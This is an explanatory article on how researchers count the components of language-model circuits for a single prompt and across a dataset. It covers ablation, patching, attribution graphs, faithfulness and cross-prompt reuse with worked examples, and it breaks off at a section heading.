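# Circuit size on one prompt and across a dataset: how the set of needed components grows

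## What is a circuit, and how is its size counted on one prompt and on many?

A circuit is a subset of a language model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a specified behavior. A component is any unit that a researcher can keep or remove, from a large block down to a single neuron. The behavior is usually narrow, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject, or adding two numbers. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow. They are appealing largely because nobody can read a whole model with billions of parameters, but a few dozen components might be manageable.

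The best-known example is a circuit for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to 26 attention heads. They got that number for a dataset, by averaging their measurements over sentences generated from 15 templates. Researchers can also trace a circuit and count its size for one prompt (one input text) at a time. Even if each prompt needs only a small circuit, the dataset may need a large one, because different prompts may need different small circuits. How much the two sizes differ is an empirical question, and it bears on whether a model handles a task with one compact algorithm or with a large collection of special-purpose rules.

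### The model as a graph

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates it layer by layer. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, while an MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

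The parts of a transformer form a graph because later parts take input from earlier ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the vector at each position as a "residual stream", a running sum that every head and MLP block takes input from and adds its output to. A head in layer 2 can therefore affect a head in layer 11 directly. In the graph, each head and block is a node, with an edge to everything downstream. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give its edge count as 32,491.

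Researchers can also divide the model into smaller parts. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, which are numbers the block computes before it projects the result back into the stream. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so some researchers count learned features instead. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate a vector of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions. They kept the part of the activity that the features missed, which accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance, in the graph as separate error nodes.

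A circuit's size depends heavily on granularity, the kind of component one counts. The five models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A circuit with a tenth of the nodes therefore has about 20 to 120 heads and blocks if those are the nodes, or over 20,000 neurons if neurons are. Some work uses "neuron" to mean the numbers an MLP block outputs, and other work uses it to mean the numbers inside the block. On a subject–verb agreement task, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits about a hundred times smaller with the numbers inside the block than with its outputs.

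Two more conventions affect the count. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, whereas Li and Subramani count a head or neuron once wherever it acts. Counting positions separately tends to inflate comparisons across prompts of different lengths, because the ninth token of one sentence has no natural counterpart in another. For text without a template, Marks and colleagues first sum a feature's effects over positions. A count also covers only the kinds of component the researcher was prepared to remove. Wang and colleagues' count of 26 heads excludes MLP blocks, which they left running in their experiments. They reported that the model could not do the task once they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first.

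Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed a common measure of size for circuits of heads, edges and neurons in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping one of its neurons counts as keeping the corresponding fraction of those edges. Most published sizes are still raw counts.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activity with something uninformative and seeing how the output changes. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average activity as a kind of constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the component's activity with its average over a reference set of prompts. If a head outputs a name,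 mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name.

A third option is the value that the component takes on another prompt, and this is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". This is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is a near twin with a different answer, "The Louvre is in". The procedure runs as follows:

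1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activity of every component.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one component's activity with the saved value.
3. Record how far the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
4. Repeat for every other component.

Patching between two prompts finds the components that handle the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the same sentence about Joe Biden. Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with who the person is, but it misses any component responsible for the answer being a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts. Prompts that differ in fewer ways will therefore usually give a smaller circuit.

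Redundancy makes tests miss components for a different reason. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, so a test that corrupts one component at a time finds neither. Inserting clean activity into a corrupted run, one component at a time, finds both. But this method fails when two components are needed jointly, because restoring only one has no effect. Real models do contain redundant heads. GPT-2 small has "backup" heads that take over naming Mary only after someone knocks out the heads that normally do it.

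### From attribution scores to a circuit

Exact patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component, or for every edge, on every prompt. Attribution scores are a cheap substitute. Write m for the metric of interest, typically the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Let z be a component's activity on the clean prompt and z′ its activity on the corrupted one. Then

score ≈ (z′ − z) · (gradient of m with respect to z),

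which is the change in activity multiplied by the rate at which m responds to it. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model yield the scores of all components at once.

The estimate assumes that m responds linearly, which it often doesn't. If the response is flat at the clean prompt, the gradient is zero, and an important component gets a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs (five were enough for them). Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), has since become a common default.

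Turning a list of scores into a circuit requires a cutoff, and the kind of cutoff determines what "size" can mean. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) sorts edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k. Li and Subramani keep the top K percent of nodes on each prompt, for values of K from 1 to 30. Under either rule, the researcher sets the size, so every prompt's circuit is the same size and only the overlap between circuits is a finding. Size can be measured if the researcher instead adds components in order of score until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behavior. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) defines size as the first k at which the circuit recovers a target share of at least 85%, and reports sizes for several targets because no single target is standard.

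Ranking by absolute value means the circuit also includes components that push against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues note that leaving them out would produce a circuit that performs better but no longer describes what the model does.

### Faithfulness

The share of behavior that a circuit recovers is its faithfulness. In the form that Marks and colleagues use,

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

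Here m(M) is the metric for the full model, m(C) is the metric after ablating everything outside the circuit C, and m(∅) is the metric after ablating everything. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 4 in the full model, 3.4 in the circuit and 0 in the fully ablated model, faithfulness is 0.85. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that values can fall outside this range, because a circuit can do better than the full model or worse than the fully ablated one.

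A circuit size based on this formula depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation often produce significantly different scores, so the k needed to reach the target can change too. Researchers also seldom claim to have found the smallest sufficient circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly, so a reported size is best read as an upper bound on the smallest sufficient set under that test.

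Marks and colleagues average m over the dataset before dividing, which gives one ratio for all the prompts together. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) computes the ratio for a single pair of clean and corrupted prompts. A circuit can reach 85% on the dataset-wide ratio while falling well below that on many individual prompts.

### Four ways to describe a dataset

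According to Wu and colleagues, earlier studies often probed a single prompt, which gave little insight into how a model handles a task as a whole. They say the field then moved to scores averaged over many prompts. In the resulting workflow, as Rai and colleagues describe it, researchers score every component on every example, average the scores, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a faithfulness target, generally 80% or more. Tracing circuits for individual prompts has recently become practical again at scale. For instance, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) recover a circuit from one run of the model, with no corrupted prompt, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.

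The prompt circuits C₁, …, Cₙ of n prompts have four natural summaries, and papers use "the circuit" for more than one of them.

- The mean prompt-circuit size is (|C₁| + … + |Cₙ|) / n, where |C| is the number of components in C.
- The union is C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ, every component that appears in at least one prompt circuit. Its size plotted against n is the growth curve.
- The consensus circuit at threshold P, in Li and Subramani's definition, contains the components that appear in at least a share P of the prompt circuits. They pair it with reuse, the average share of a prompt circuit that lies inside the consensus circuit.
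- The averaged circuit contains the k components whose scores, averaged over all prompts, are largest in absolute value.

At P = 100%, the consensus circuit contains only the components that all n prompts share. It grows as P falls, and at P = 1/n it is the union of the per-prompt circuits. Li and Subramani vary P between 50% and 100%, so their consensus circuits exclude components found in the circuits of fewer than half the prompts.

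The averaged circuit is built directly from component scores averaged across prompts, without first forming prompt circuits. A component that scores +6 on one prompt and −6 on another therefore averages to zero and drops out, although it matters on both.

### Three prompts worked through

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, e}. The mean circuit size is 3, and the union has 5 components. All three circuits contain a and b, so the consensus circuit is {a, b} at any threshold above one third, and reuse is 2/3. The growth curve is 3, 4, 5.

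To see what averaging does, one needs scores. These are invented, with signs chosen so that a positive score means a contribution to the right answer:

| Component | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| b | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| c | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |

The averaged top 3 is {a, b, c}. It includes c rather than d or e because c has a larger effect on the one prompt where it acts, although d and e are just as necessary on their own prompts. This example assumes that contributions add up, which real ones may not (backup heads are one reason), and that full ablation brings the metric to zero. Faithfulness is then the kept score divided by the total. For this circuit it is 24/24 (100%) on the first prompt, 18/23 (78%) on the second, 18/22 (82%) on the third, and 60/69 (about 87%) pooled over the dataset.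 A researcher with an 85% target would accept the circuit and report a size of 3, even though it misses the target on two of the three prompts.

The choice of target does a lot of work here. The table below applies the same rule throughout, adding components in order of score until faithfulness reaches the target:

| Faithfulness target | Mean prompt-circuit size | Union size | Averaged circuit size |
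|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 85% | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 95% | 3 | 5 | 5 |

At a target of 70%, components a and b are enough for every prompt, so the union does not grow as prompts are added. At targets from 85% to 95%, each prompt needs only three components, but covering all the prompts always takes more than three. The averaged circuit grows from three components to five as the target rises over this range.

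A fourth prompt with the circuit {a, b, c} would leave the union at 5, while one with the circuit {a, b, f} would raise it to 6. The mean prompt-circuit size is 3 in both cases.

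## How few components account for a single prompt?

The graph for a single prompt typically contains between a few dozen and a few hundred nodes, from a pool of hundreds of thousands of neurons or millions of learned features. The number depends a lot on where the researcher sets the cutoff, and even a good graph accounts for only part of what the model does on the prompt. Researchers draw these graphs in two main ways, either by replacing the model's MLP blocks with learned features or by working with the model's own neurons.

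### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies Anthropic's feature-based method to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The method traces one next token back through the features that contributed to it, producing an attribution graph.

They begin by training a transcoder, a second network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, but it approximates the MLP's computation instead of reconstructing a single vector. In their cross-layer version, each feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and their largest for Haiku had 30 million, with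 an average of 235 active.

When transcoder features replace the 18-layer model's MLP blocks, its top prediction matches the original's on only about half of a set of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the model found easy. To close the gap on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms, the differences between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's reconstructions. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws from every other, and the denominators that the model uses to rescale its vectors. By construction, the repaired model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

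Freezing makes the effect of one feature on another linear. If feature s has activity a and a connection of weight w to a later feature t, the edge from s to t has the value a · w. The input to t, before its activation threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, active features at particular token positions, the error terms and the output logits.

This graph is far too big to look at, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last step is to prune it. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix of shares A. The influence of one node on another, along paths of every length, is then

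B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence. It then prunes edges in a similar way, with a threshold of about 98%.

Suppose the output logit receives 6 from feature x, 2.5 from feature y and −1.5 from feature z. By absolute value, their shares of the input are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. If half of x's input comes from an earlier feature w, then w has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, even though it has no direct edge to the output. The four features' influences add up to 1.3. The top two, x and w, make up 69% of this total, and adding y would bring it to 88%. A threshold of 80% therefore keeps x and w and drops y, although y supplies a quarter of the logit's direct input. The 80% is a share of summed influence scores, so it doesn't mean that the model would keep 80%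 of its behavior if someone ablated everything else.

Ameisen and colleagues measure what the pruned graph explains with a completeness score. Roughly, this is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes in the graph, with both error terms and pruned nodes counting as unexplained. They give these figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
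|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 12 percentage points, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 4. There is no obvious place to stop, and Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep graphs readable. They find that the default settings generally cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the behavior explained by about 20%. Later work has used similar settings. For example, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also keeps the features behind 80% of the effect on the output, but uses an edge threshold of 95%.

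Some of the sparsity comes from the transcoder's training, which penalizes many active features. The Anthropic team aimed for counts in the low hundreds per token because those seemed to give interpretable graphs. At the averages above, a ten-token prompt would have about 880 active features in the 18-layer model and 2,350 in Haiku before any pruning. A weaker penalty would presumably leave more. The size of a pruned graph therefore depends on at least two choices by the researcher, as well as on the model.

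### The Dallas prompt in Claude

One of the clearest attribution graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, grouped the features in this graph by hand and found a two-step route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". They also found direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features that bypass the Texas features.

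The graph describes a substitute for Haiku, so the researchers tested the groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

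These results are good evidence that the groups do roughly what their labels suggest, but weaker evidence that the graph contains everything that matters. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change an answer, so the researchers had to push them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Components outside the group may carry some of the same information. More systematic tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature. But when they perturbed both the real model and its substitute, the two diverged more and more over later layers.

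Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Prompts with small, readable graphs may therefore be unusual, so it would be risky to treat the size of those graphs as typical.

### Neuron circuits

Arora and colleagues score the model's own MLP neurons without using a dictionary, so their graphs need no error terms. Like other attribution scores, their method, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies a neuron's activity by a gradient. Unlike the others, RelP treats attention patterns, normalization denominators and the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function as constants on the backward pass. It leaves the forward pass unchanged.

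The experiments used Llama models, in which a neuron's activity is the product of two numbers that both depend on the block's input. If these are 3 and 4, the activity is 12, but multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. RelP also corrects for this double counting by halving the gradient at each such product. The total score then stays the same from layer to layer, so it is reasonable to set a cutoff as a share of the total. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments.

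One experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The metric was the sum of the five largest logits, and the circuit included every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. This left 257 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. The cutoff applies to each neuron separately, so the circuit's size isn't fixed in advance and can vary between prompts.

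The cutoff applies to each neuron separately, so it doesn't measure how much of the metric the 257 neurons explain together. Each has a score of at least 0.5% of the metric in absolute value, and these absolute values add up to over 128%. The total can exceed 100% because an early neuron gets credit for effects that pass through later neurons, which get credit for them too. A thousand neurons contributing 0.4% each would all fall below the cutoff, however large their combined effect.

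The published diagram of this circuit shows only 23 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked them by hand because their descriptions looked meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that match the ones in Claude: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". The similarity to Claude is striking, because this is a different model split into different components. But 23 shouldn't be taken as the size of the circuit, since the other 234 neurons passed the same numerical test.

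They had also removed 12 neurons by hand before counting. These neurons appeared in every dataset, at many token positions, and seemed to provide no task-specific information. Removing them makes sense for explaining one answer, but they are the neurons most likely to appear in every prompt's circuit. Leaving them out therefore makes each circuit slightly smaller and makes the overlap between circuits look lower.

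### Why a dataset circuit can be just as small

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Ablating those neurons also removed nearly all of the behavior. This result is for a dataset: for each of four sentence templates, they averaged scores over 300 training pairs and tested the circuit on 40 held-out pairs. The circuit was still slightly smaller than the one for the single question about Dallas.

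Covering more prompts may still take more neurons. The sentences in each template have nearly the same structure, such as "The secretaries near the cars", so the same neurons can do the same job at the same position every time. Each template also had its own circuit, and the figure of 200 is an average result over the four, so it doesn't measure how many neurons all four would need together.

The two experiments also measure different things. The agreement experiment paired each sentence with one whose subject had the opposite number, and its metric was the difference between the logits of two verb forms. Neurons that do the same thing for both sentences therefore score zero. The Dallas trace had no paired sentence and compared every neuron with zero activity, so it could pick up neurons that help produce any capital city, or any answer at all. Arora and colleagues did find small agreement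 circuits without using paired sentences in training, but they still tested those circuits on the logit difference between verb forms.

Both figures count the same neuron separately at each token position, so they may overstate the number of distinct neurons. For example, in a larger, 500-node circuit for one of the agreement templates, a single neuron in layer 19 appears at three positions.

### What a single-prompt graph leaves out

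Some of an attribution graph's input comes from error terms, which nobody can interpret or trace further back. This is usually tolerable, but when Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms. The researchers could see features for refusing the request but not what had activated them.

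Attribution graphs include the information that attention heads move, but they don't represent heads as nodes. They also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attended where it did. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt", which is the interesting part. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph doesn't explain how the model identified the right option. Neuron circuits traced with RelP have the same limitation, while Franco and colleagues trace prompt circuits through attention signals instead.

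Pruning drops many nodes with small effects, and researchers then simplify further. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a large fraction of the active features on a prompt do something obvious, such as registering that the text is about numbers. The model needs these features, but diagrams tend to omit them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. In Qwen-3 models, they found features for the planned word and showed that these affected the choice, but only a modest share of the circuit's influence passed through them. Much of the rest probably went through features that call for an article without deciding between "a" and "an".

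By default, an attribution graph contains only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the inactivity of these "can't answer" features is part of the explanation, but they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt about Jordan with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

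The Dallas and Oakland graphs need features for different states, Texas and California respectively. Similarly, on 36 + 59, Haiku uses a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. On a problem such as 47 + 28, whose answer also ends in 5, it uses a feature for 7 and 8 instead. Even a complete graph for one prompt can't show how many such alternatives exist.

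### From one prompt to a global account

A joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. They can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The obvious remedy is to trace many prompts and combine the graphs, but the report leaves that to future work.

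Dictionaries tend to split a general concept into several specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. If two prompts activate different "say during" features, their graphs will look different even if the underlying mechanism is the same. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of sharing they find between prompts as a lower bound. A union of feature circuits could likewise grow because the dictionary splits concepts, even if the model uses no new mechanisms. Grouping features by role can help, though the Anthropic team had to do this by hand.

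Another approach is to study the connections between features instead of individual prompts. Part of the connection between two features is the same on every input, and one can calculate it directly from the transcoder's weights. Ameisen and colleagues call this part a virtual weight. But because millions of features share one residual stream, nearly all of them have some connection. Many pairs have large virtual weights but are never active together, so the connection has no effect, a problem known as interference. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights went unused.

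They tried two ways to filter out the interference. The first multiplies each virtual weight V by a measure of how active the source feature i is when the target feature j is active:

adjusted weight = V · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where E is an average over many tokens. This made the strongest connections easier to interpret. But it also gave high values to some tiny virtual weights, so the result depends heavily on which features happen to occur together. It handles inhibition badly too, since a feature that reliably silences another will rarely be active at the same time.

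The second way looks only at features from a narrow domain. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems and restricted the map to features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and the map generalized what they had seen on 36 + 59. Their map for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features. A typical pruned graph has dozens or hundreds of nodes, but the counts aren't directly comparable because the map includes features that are active without necessarily influencing the answer. The map also ignores connections that run through attention. Ameisen and colleagues write that their work falls short of the goal "by only offering a locally valid attribution graph".

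Combining graphs might also fail to produce one compact circuit because the model doesn't have one. Hanna and Ameisen found that in successful planning circuits, features for a planned word often activate other features that prepare for it. But the models used different mechanisms to choose "a" or "an" and to finish a rhyming couplet, and a model could plan on the first task while showing little sign of planning on the second.

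## Do prompts of the same task use the same components?

Prompts of the same task mostly share attention heads and MLP blocks but few neurons. The most systematic evidence comes from Li and Subramani, who traced 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks in five models and counted how often the same components came up. When prompts share few components, the combined set of components can keep growing as more prompts are added, because each new prompt can bring in components that earlier ones didn't use.

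### A thousand prompt circuits per task

The Addition task is to add two-digit numbers, and the Boolean Logic task is to evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)". Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task about Mary and John. CopyColors is a multiple-choice question about the color of an object that the prompt describes, and ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are sets of multiple-choice science questions. The models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have at most about 4 billion parameters.

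Each prompt had a corrupted version with a different answer. For Addition, this was another sum, and for the multiple-choice tasks, it was the same question with the options in a different order. Li and Subramani scored every component with EAP-IG and, separately, with RelP, and kept the top K% on each prompt. At K = 10%, a prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B has 24 components when the components are heads and blocks, or about 24,000 when they are neurons.

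With Cᵢ for the circuit of prompt i and n for the number of prompts, the consensus circuit at threshold P is

S(P) = {c : the share of the circuits C₁, …, Cₙ that contain c is at least P},

and the formula for reuse is

reuse(P) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |S(P) ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

High reuse doesn't guarantee that the shared components matter, so they also set the whole consensus circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing anything from a model tends to do some damage. They therefore compared this with removing a random set of other components, with the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks:

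necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the consensus circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The components shared by a task's prompts might also matter just as much for other tasks. The specificity gap tests this. It is the drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own consensus circuit, minus the average drop after ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. A gap of zero means that ablating another task's circuit reduces accuracy as much, on average, as ablating the task's own.

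The results at K = 10% and P = 50% were as follows:

| Components | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Neuron reuse of 3.9% is low but above chance. If each prompt's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of the circuits, so reuse would be about zero.

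Stricter thresholds widen the difference in reuse between neurons and larger components. Under EAP-IG, heads and blocks have a mean reuse of 60.8% if the consensus circuit requires a component to be in 85% of the prompt circuits, and 38.5% if it has to be in all 1,000. Neuron reuse is below 2% at P = 75% and effectively zero at P = 85%. Replacing components with their average activity instead of zero gave similar results for necessity and specificity.

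### Heads and blocks recur on every task

Part of the high reuse at the coarse level follows from how few MLP blocks there are. In Gemma 2 2B Instruct, a prompt circuit has 24 components, and on Addition nearly all of those EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 blocks, and any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, whatever the model is doing. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt circuit has 70 components, which on Addition include all 28 of the model's blocks, so reuse is at least 40%. The small number of blocks can't fully explain the high reuse, because RelP selects fewer blocks and its median reuse was still 78.4%.

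The specificity gap of 0.7 points is stronger evidence against the idea that these circuits describe a task. For example, ablating the circuit for science questions hurts Addition about as much as ablating the circuit for Addition does. Circuits for different tasks often share most of their components. Li and Subramani measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.56 for pairs of different tasks under EAP-IG. In the Gemma models it ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI were identical.

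Addition was a partial exception. For each pair of tasks, the paper separated the components that both circuits contain from those that only one contains, this time at P = 100%. Ablating the components found only in Addition's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on Addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, ablating the shared components reduced accuracy more than ablating the unshared ones, and ablating the unshared ones reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself.

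In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appear in the consensus circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text, a common pattern that seems to let a head have little effect. Another attends to the tokens each task is about, such as the digits in Addition and the names in IOI. This head seems to do a similar job on every task, so it would be important but not informative about any particular task.

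### Neurons recur more on some tasks than on others

The values vary widely around the median of 3.9%. The next table gives the number of neurons in each consensus circuit of Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG at P = 50%, followed in brackets by that number as a share of one prompt circuit. The counts are sums of figures that Li and Subramani report for parts of each circuit.

| Task | K = 1% | K = 10% |
|---|---|---|
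| CopyColors | 763 (32%) | 6,874 (29%) |
| Boolean Logic | 332 (14%) | 2,862 (12%) |
| IOI | 226 (9%) | 1,824 (8%) |
| Addition | 348 (15%) | 851 (4%) |
| ARC Easy | 73 (3%) | 460 (2%) |
| ARC Challenge | 37 (2%) | 173 (1%) |

CopyColors and ARC are unsurprisingly at opposite ends of the range, since CopyColors prompts all look alike and have only four possible answers, while ARC questions can cover any topic in school science. Addition also uses a fixed template, but its consensus circuit is small, perhaps because each prompt needs neurons for its own numbers.

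The overlap also depends on K. A circuit of 24,000 neurons is about a hundred times as large as the circuits of a few hundred neurons that Arora and colleagues found, so most of its neurons probably have little effect on the answer. At K = 1%, the consensus circuit makes up a larger share of each prompt circuit on every task, which suggests that high-scoring neurons recur across prompts more than marginal ones. But the difference is large only for Addition, and even there at least 85% of a typical prompt circuit lies outside the consensus.

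In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found mean reuse of 17.3% for sparse autoencoder features and 9.4% for neurons. Features might be expected to recur more because they are meant to capture concepts that several neurons share. Most of the difference came from Addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. On Boolean Logic and both ARC tasks, feature reuse was only 2% to 5%. The autoencoders had about 16,000 features per layer. Only features that differed between a prompt and its corrupted twin received a score, so K% here means a share of those features, which numbered between about 10,700 and 31,100 per prompt.

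Dictionary size doesn't seem to be the main reason for low reuse, at least on these tasks. Splitting concepts into several features could have lowered these figures, but with dictionaries four times as large, reuse stayed the same on CopyColors and IOI and dropped only slightly on Addition.

A consensus circuit can also miss the features that determine the answer. The IOI consensus circuit had 256 features at P = 50%, and ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani ablated each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

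In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found signs of more sharing. They traced the features behind a model's internal representation of concepts such as toxicity, rather than those behind its next token. Their graphs for different prompts differed at the edges but shared a core of features that appeared early and persisted through the network. This is compatible with low reuse, because a small core can recur often and still make up little of each graph.

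A stronger counterexample is subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, built a circuit for it from 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plurals. The head carries this information to the end of the phrase, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Copying the activity of these components from a plural sentence into the matching singular sentence shifted the model's verb preference 83% as far as changing the subject itself did. The researchers found the circuit using phrases like "The key to the cabinet", but it also worked on other constructions and on sentences from Wikipedia.

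These results are averages over sentence pairs, so individual sentences may still rely on other neurons. Yao and colleagues also selected some components by hand, and they say the circuit isn't the complete mechanism. Still, agreement probably differs from the tasks above because the model needs only one piece of information on every prompt, whether the subject is singular or plural. IOI requires a different name each time, and a science quiz requires different facts.

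### What low reuse implies for the union

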